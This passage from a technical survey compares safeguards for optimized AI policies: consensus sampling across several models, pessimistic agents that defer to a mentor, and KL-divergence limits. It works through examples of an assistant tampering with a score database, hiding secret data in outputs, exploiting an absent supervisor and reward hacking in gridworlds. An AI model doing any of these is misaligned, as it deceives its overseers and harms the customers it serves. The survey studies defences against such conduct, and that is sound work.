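2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the mean of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose three models each give probabilities to a few standard answers to a refund request, and s is 2. The answer "pay the refund into a new account" is sampled from one model. The three models give this answer probabilities of 0, 0.05 and 0.6. The mean of the two lowest is 0.025 and the mean of all three is about 0.217, so the method accepts the answer with probability 0.025/0.217, or about 12%. If all three models gave it the same probability, the method would always accept it.

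The chance that one round both draws an output and accepts it is exactly the mean of the s lowest probabilities, here 0.025. This can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whichever ones they are. Adding up over all unsafe outputs and R rounds gives

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

If the two safest models each threaten a customer once in a million emails and R is 4, the method threatens a customer at most four times in a million, even if the third model writes only threats. The method caps the density ratio at R relative to the average of the safe models, and its designers don't need to identify those models.

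The cap applies to each response separately, so the factors multiply over a sequence of emails. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an unsafe model can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret through each response. With R = 3, the limit is two bits per response, which could add up to 2,500 characters of text over 10,000 emails.

### How often it abstains

If a single round succeeds with probability Z, the method abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output.

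Suppose two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2. Then Z is at least 0.1, and with ten rounds the method abstains at most 35% of the time. Lowering that limit below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on both worst-case risk and abstention, and that a method that never abstains has a worst-case risk factor of at least 1/Z. Their limit on abstention also requires a majority of the models to be safe.

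Low overlap is the main practical obstacle. Suppose one good model writes "Hello" in 90% of its emails and "Dear" in the rest, while another does the reverse. If nothing else differs, their overlap is 0.2. With ten independent differences of this kind, the overlap falls to 0.0018, and a four-round method might abstain more than 99% of the time, although both models are harmless. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models had little overlap even when their training was the same. They point out that overlap can fall less steeply if a model's first choice of style determines the later ones. Overlap is also more likely for short, constrained answers, such as whether to approve a refund.

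They tested the method on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated ordinary pictures, and a third generated pictures that looked equally ordinary but hid a fictitious credit card number. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

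Because the test used only 30 prompts, these results are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 12%. The test was also easy, and Kalai and colleagues call it a sanity check. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third assigned its own picture a probability of one, which made that picture easy to spot.

### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. Its "reliable" variant chooses a rejected output instead of abstaining. After R rejections, it keeps the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, and it returns the output with the largest total.

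In simulations with a minority of unsafe models, the original method abstained on 72% of requests and the variant on none. The "safe rate" rose from 20% to 83%, but it is the share of all requests that end with an output from a safe model, so each abstention lowers it. Outputs from unsafe models also rose, from about 8% of requests to 17%. Among the requests each method answered, 83% of the variant's outputs came from safe models, compared with 72% of the original's. But if an abstention would have sent the request to a clerk, the company might well prefer the original.

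The variant's guarantee has an extra term, (1 − Z)^R times the chance that a forced answer is unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible for large R. But (1 − Z)^R is also the original method's abstention rate, which was about 0.72 in these simulations, so most of the variant's answers must have been forced. The forced choice also depends on the highest probabilities, which an unsafe model can raise freely. The researchers created the unsafe models by altering the output probabilities of real ones. They classified answers by where they came from, not by whether they did harm.

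### The lowest probability or an average of the lowest few

If the first of the three models is correct that clerks never pay refunds into new accounts, the pessimistic imitator never does so either, as long as it keeps that model. Consensus sampling does so in 2.5% of rounds. Its guarantee still holds, because the two safe models' average rate is also 2.5%, but it reproduces part of the second model's error.

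Setting s to 1 would make consensus sampling use only the lowest probability. A single bad model could then make it abstain on every request by giving zero probability to every sensible answer. Averaging the lowest few probabilities limits one model's ability to block answers. The pessimistic imitator lets any model it keeps block an answer, but a clerk's answers can remove a bad model.

The two methods also rest on different assumptions. The pessimistic imitator requires one of its models, of which there may be millions, to be exactly right about the clerks. Consensus sampling can do without an exactly right model, but at least s of its few models must rarely do harm on the request at hand. Five imitators trained on the clerks' emails might all often do harm when the score database first opens.

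Developers could also limit an optimized policy's KL divergence from the consensus sampler. The sampler gives each output at most R times the probability that the average of the safe models gives it, so a policy within b nats of the sampler is within b + ln R nats of that average. For R = 4, ln R is about 1.39 nats. This bound follows directly from the definitions and resembles the transfer result for the pessimistic imitator. Here too, b must be very small to keep a rare act rare.

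### Pessimism about the world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies pessimism to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its beliefs about a demonstrator. The agent has a list of world models, which predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get after each action. It keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95%, and follows the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

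Suppose that in one world model, with a weight of 0.9, the reward is whatever the score database records. In another, with a weight of 0.1, it is how satisfied the customers are. Both models predict a reward of 0.8 for honest work. For tampering with the database, the first predicts 1 and the second 0.1. An agent that averages over the models expects 0.91 from tampering, so it tampers. A pessimistic agent that has to cover 95% of the total weight keeps both models. Its worst case is then 0.1 for tampering and 0.8 for honest work, so it works honestly. If it had to cover only 85%, it would keep only the first model and tamper. Cohen and Hutter give a similar example but caution that the argument is informal.

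An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it can also let a mentor act for it. The mentor is a human or another policy that the designers trust. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. The mentor chooses the action if copying the mentor in that world would bring more reward than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

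### A guarantee about unprecedented events

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as someone altering a score, and suppose the agent's world models can do enough computation to recognize it. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − share) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true world model. The other quantity, c, is the relative weight of a gloomy twin that agrees with the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

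This construction works like the twins in Theorem 1, but here the twin makes the agent safer. As long as the agent keeps the twin, the worst case for causing E is zero, so the agent does something else or leaves the choice to the mentor. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. If the mentor would never take an action, and this is easy enough to check, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly never takes it either.

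The agent treats harmless novelties the same way, so a clerk would have to write the first email in Icelandic. A clerk would also have to write the first email of 2030, because every action the agent could take would cause that event. Once the event has happened and rewards continue as usual, the evidence rules out the pessimistic model that predicted they would fall.

The required share can be extremely high. If w is one in a million and the twin's program is 40 bits longer than the true model's, the agent must leave out no more than about one part in 10^20 of the posterior to limit the risk to 1%. A long record of the mentor's actions can raise w, but even with w close to one, the agent can leave out only about one part in 10^14.

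Ebtekar and Cohen avoid choosing a share by allowing for a large negative reward, −L. If a pessimistic model has a weight of 2^(−40), L must be about a trillion to outweigh a possible gain of 1. Control passes to a mentor whenever the predicted value drops below a fixed threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing policy never triggers a low-complexity event before a mentor has done so. The agent's average shortfall against its best mentor also shrinks to zero, and it explores with a mentor's guidance less and less often.

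### Whether the agent would do better than imitation

Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, and that the chance of it asking for help approaches zero. They give no bound on how long either takes. In a toy example, the mentor chooses heads or tails at every step by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns one half. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is, so it earns more than the mentor.

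The argument for realistic tasks is only informal. People often overlook useful patterns that, given what they have observed, are 99% likely to be real. An agent that is 99% pessimistic would exploit those patterns, so it should do better than an imitator of people. This argument is reasonable, but 99% is far below the level of pessimism that the safety guarantee appears to need. The agent could still use common patterns at a much higher level, since a pattern that halved the weight of its rivals with each email would reach odds of 10^14 to 1 after 47 emails. It would have much more trouble with rare patterns, which people are also most likely to have missed.

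The agent is no easier to run than the pessimistic imitator. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only when its class of world models is very simple.

### Several models in KL-regularized training

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) analyzes a pessimistic method for learning from a fixed dataset, but its results cover how quickly the method learns, not what harm it prevents. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives exact solutions for a policy tied to several reference models at once.

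The protection that several imitators provide depends on how the designers combine them. Suppose there are two imitators, and one assigns a threat a probability of 0.1 while the other assigns it a probability of one in a billion. The table covers the case where the optimized policy always sends an email.

| What the designers limit | KL cost of a certain threat | Highest probability of a threat within 1 nat |
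|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the average of the two imitators | 3.0 nats | 56% |
| Average of the two divergences | 11.5 nats | 11% |
| Divergence from the lower of the two probabilities | 20.7 nats | 5% |

Developers can calculate all three for a handful of networks. They could also set a separate limit of b nats on the divergence from each network. The policy would then be within b nats of the clerks if one of the networks matched them exactly, but a network trained on a finite record is unlikely to do so.

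Kalai and colleagues also suggest training large models to stay close to a small one that is too weak to hide messages or plant vulnerabilities. Because the large models would all stay close to the same small model, they would overlap more, and consensus sampling would abstain less often. The researchers leave how to train such models to future work.

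## Whether distance from human behavior separates harmful from useful novelty

Caps, stricter divergences and pessimistic imitators all keep the optimized policy close to what people do. They protect against dangerous acts only if the demonstrator would almost never do them. Even then, they also discourage many very useful acts that people never do.

### Four kinds of act

| | Useful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
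| Clerks do it | Correct a customer's bill | Give a customer's address to a man who claims to be her husband |
| Clerks never do it | Find the same billing error in 40,000 accounts overnight and refund every one | Alter the scores in the database |

Designers limit divergence from the clerks to prevent acts like altering the scores. The same limit also discourages the overnight refunds, and it does little to prevent the leaked address. If clerks fall for this trick once in 500 attempts, a perfect imitator will fall for it equally often. The man will probably give full marks for the address, so training for marks favors handing it over. An assistant that always does so has a KL divergence of only 6.2 nats from the clerks. Cohen and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming only that the demonstrator avoids particular outcomes. That assumption is reasonable for tampering, but people do commit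 fraud and make careless mistakes.

Clerks are unable to send 40,000 refunds overnight and unwilling to alter the scores, so an accurate model of their behavior gives both acts a tiny probability. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) observes that a KL penalty doesn't depend on which responses are correct.

Suppose the imitator gives the refunds and the tampering each a probability of one in a million. A KL budget of 6.2 nats is just enough for the assistant to send the refunds half the time or to tamper half the time. If the refunds earn a reward of 9.5 and tampering earns 10, the best policy under a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 tampers about 148 times as often as it sends refunds, according to the formula from He and colleagues.

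A limit works better if the imitator gives the useful act much more probability than the harmful one. A clerk who noticed the billing error might at least start on the refunds, so suppose the imitator gives the refunds a probability of one in a thousand and tampering one in a billion. A KL limit of 2.8 nats then allows the refunds half the time and tampering up to 15% of the time. A 500-fold cap on the density ratio also allows the refunds half the time, but it limits tampering to one in two million. This advantage shrinks as useful acts go further beyond what people can do, because the imitator gives them less probability.

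*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of both useful and harmful novelty. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, once turned a game in its favor with a move that no human would have recommended. Other agents have earned high scores by exploiting bugs in a simulator, which no designer would have recommended either. If a model of human players gave each of these a probability of one in 10,000, an agent that did either with certainty would have a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from that model. Leike and colleagues conclude that an agent has to understand its user's intentions to tell useful novelty from harmful novelty.

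### Wanting what people cannot do

Some readers of the paper by Cohen and colleagues objected that its plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't, at which point designers would need a more direct definition of good and bad than resemblance to people. Cohen and colleagues partly concede this, since they offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not to the highest performance.

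A policy that stays close to human behavior could still be much more useful than people are. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and people get each step right 90% of the time. They finish the whole job without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts, but a policy that never makes a mistake is only 10.5 nats from them. Leike and colleagues say that superhuman performance from imitation typically comes from this kind of consistency and from speed. Reliably producing an idea that people would have once in 10^40 attempts would require 92 nats, and a limit that high would permit almost anything else too. Even 10.5 nats is enough for a policy to do something more than three-quarters of the time that people do once in a million attempts.

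How much a policy can achieve within a KL budget also depends on the demonstrator. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying close to a weak reference policy fundamentally limits performance. Designers could therefore replace the clerks with better demonstrators, such as a team of experts with months to work on each problem.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider how much developers could accomplish by using a language model only to predict people. They hope to reach the "max human" level, meaning what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in perhaps five years. They think the approach stops being safe beyond that level, because a model asked for something no human group could produce will almost certainly predict an AI producing it.

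Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that an AI wrote the text it is predicting. An AI would write a certain brilliant proof one time in ten, and a person would write it one time in a billion. Once the proof appears, the odds are 100 to 1 that the author is an AI. A policy that always writes the proof has a KL divergence of only about 16 nats from the model. After the proof, even a policy that copies the model exactly is mostly copying its predictions of an AI, so staying close to the model no longer keeps the policy close to human behavior.

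Hubinger and colleagues treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a model like this, but they are unsure when that description is accurate. They advise developers to try increasingly unlikely requests until performance stops improving. They hope work below the max-human level will be enough to help make the next generation of models safe. Leike and colleagues also think imitators could serve as research assistants, but they doubt imitation will stay competitive in the long run.

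### Whether rewards generalize further than behavior

One reply to the objection is that reinforcement learning also has to extrapolate. If past rewards are a good guide to what people would reward in a new situation, past behavior may be an equally good guide to what would be normal there, though normal behavior can still be harmful. But people can confidently reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria, even if achieving it took steps they would never have taken themselves.

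Leike and colleagues also think rewards might generalize more easily than behavior. They assume that, for many tasks, people find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. But results they reproduce from nine Atari games suggest caution. Reward models trained on people's preferences tracked the true score well in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) reports experiments in seven simulated tasks, in which agents first learned from data without reward hacking. In the three robot-control tasks, policies that stopped learning after this stage did much worse than agents trained on the true reward, which is unsurprising because the initial data there came from random movements. But when the researchers fitted a reward model to the initial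 data, froze it and used it for further training, the agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In another task, the frozen reward model led to reward hacking. In one run with a simulated legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

Learned rewards may therefore generalize further than imitated behavior on average and still fail in the same situations. When a software fault first opens access to the score database, neither the clerks' emails nor the customers' past marks contain examples of tampering. The imitator may give tampering too much probability, and the altered database will show a perfect score. The two errors are more likely to occur together if developers build the imitator and the reward model from the same language model.

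A possible compromise is to compare behavior at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of everything the assistant did. Designers might allow 50 nats of divergence over the full text but only 0.1 nats over the summaries. The assistant could then use methods no clerk would think of. If one in a million of the imitator's summaries mentioned tampering, at most 1.2% of the assistant's could. But this protects the company only if the summaries reveal the tampering, and it would still discourage results that people have never achieved.

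### Whether any penalty favors real improvement

Opryshko and colleagues also tested whether a penalty of any strength would rank a truly better policy above both a safe policy and a reward-hacking one. They used four gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the cells of a small grid:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a faulty cell gives it 5 points each time it pushes the box down.
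- In Absent Supervisor, a forbidden shortcut costs points only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes the agent earn 10 points for rocks that should cost it 1.

Each gridworld experiment used three policies. The Frozen policy learned in a version without the exploit and then stopped learning, the Hacking policy trained on the observed reward, and the Oracle policy trained on the true reward. Each policy's score was its observed reward J minus λD, where D is its divergence from the Frozen policy in the states and actions it visits, measured with either KL or the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

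The Oracle policy scores higher than the Frozen policy if λ is less than (J_Oracle − J_Frozen)/D_Oracle. If the Hacking policy has the larger divergence, the Oracle policy scores higher than it when λ is more than (J_Hacking − J_Oracle)/(D_Hacking − D_Oracle). When hacking earns the most observed reward, some λ satisfies both conditions only if

(J_Hacking − J_Frozen)/D_Hacking < (J_Oracle − J_Frozen)/D_Oracle

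In other words, hacking must gain less observed reward per unit of divergence than real improvement does. Suppose the Frozen policy gets an observed reward of 5, the Oracle policy 8 and the Hacking policy 20. If the Oracle policy's divergence is 2, the Hacking policy's divergence must be more than 10.

The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable λ existed. The policies chose moves either by a softmax over estimated values or by usually taking the move with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.

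| Choice of moves | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best move, 5% random | √chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Best move, 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no run had a suitable λ. Even where one existed, it could differ between runs, and designers who didn't know the true reward would still have to find it.

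This test is small, and its reference was a safe policy in a toy environment, not a model of people. It also ranked three finished policies without training any policy under the penalty. Such training might find a fourth policy that does better than the Frozen one but not as well as the Oracle. That may be why Laidlaw and colleagues got higher true reward from occupancy penalties in their own tomato-watering gridworld.

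Opryshko and colleagues ran the test to support an alternative that doesn't measure distance from a safe policy. Before an agent learns from a surprising reward, their method simulates further training with and without that experience. It discards the experience if including it would lower the return that the agent's current model predicts. The resulting agents performed about as well as the Oracle in all seven tasks. But the method needs initial data free of hacking, and in Tomato Watering it worked only when the researchers supplied a world model that the bucket couldn't affect.

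### When a weak penalty takes effect too late

A KL penalty weak enough to allow large improvements may fail to preserve good responses the base model already gives. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* for REINFORCE, a basic training method that follows the gradient of expected reward. They construct a task with a single prompt and a base model that gives the best response at least one time in six. If training must end within a small distance ε of the highest possible reward, the probability of the best response first falls to roughly e^(−c/√ε), where c is a constant, while the average reward keeps rising. Recovering from this "coverage collapse" takes exponentially many steps, whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

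The decline can begin when a fairly good response is much more common than the best one. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and probabilities of 17%, 70% and 13%. Each training step changes a response's score in proportion to its probability, so the score of the response with reward 0.9 rises fastest. At first, both the best and the worst responses become less likely.

The penalty does little to stop this, because training can get within ε of the maximum only if λ shrinks in proportion to ε. A penalty with coefficient λ in effect adds λ ln(β/π) to the reward for a response that has become rarer than under the base model. At λ = 1/64, this offsets a 0.1 difference in reward only once the response is about 600 times rarer.

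The proof assumes exact gradients, a fixed reference and a separate adjustable score for each response. It shows only that such a task exists, though Huang and colleagues expect the same problem in realistic training. The theorem is about how fast a policy learns, not how dangerous it is. The "best" response is the one with the highest reward, so if that response were tampering, the collapse would make tampering rarer for a while.

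Their remedy is to use a stronger penalty but repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that these resets produced higher true reward than a single round of training. But by its calculation, k rounds have the same optimum as one round with a penalty k times weaker. In the earlier example, the best policy's rate of the one-in-a-million act would therefore rise from 0.015% with one round at λ = 0.2 to 99.8% with four.
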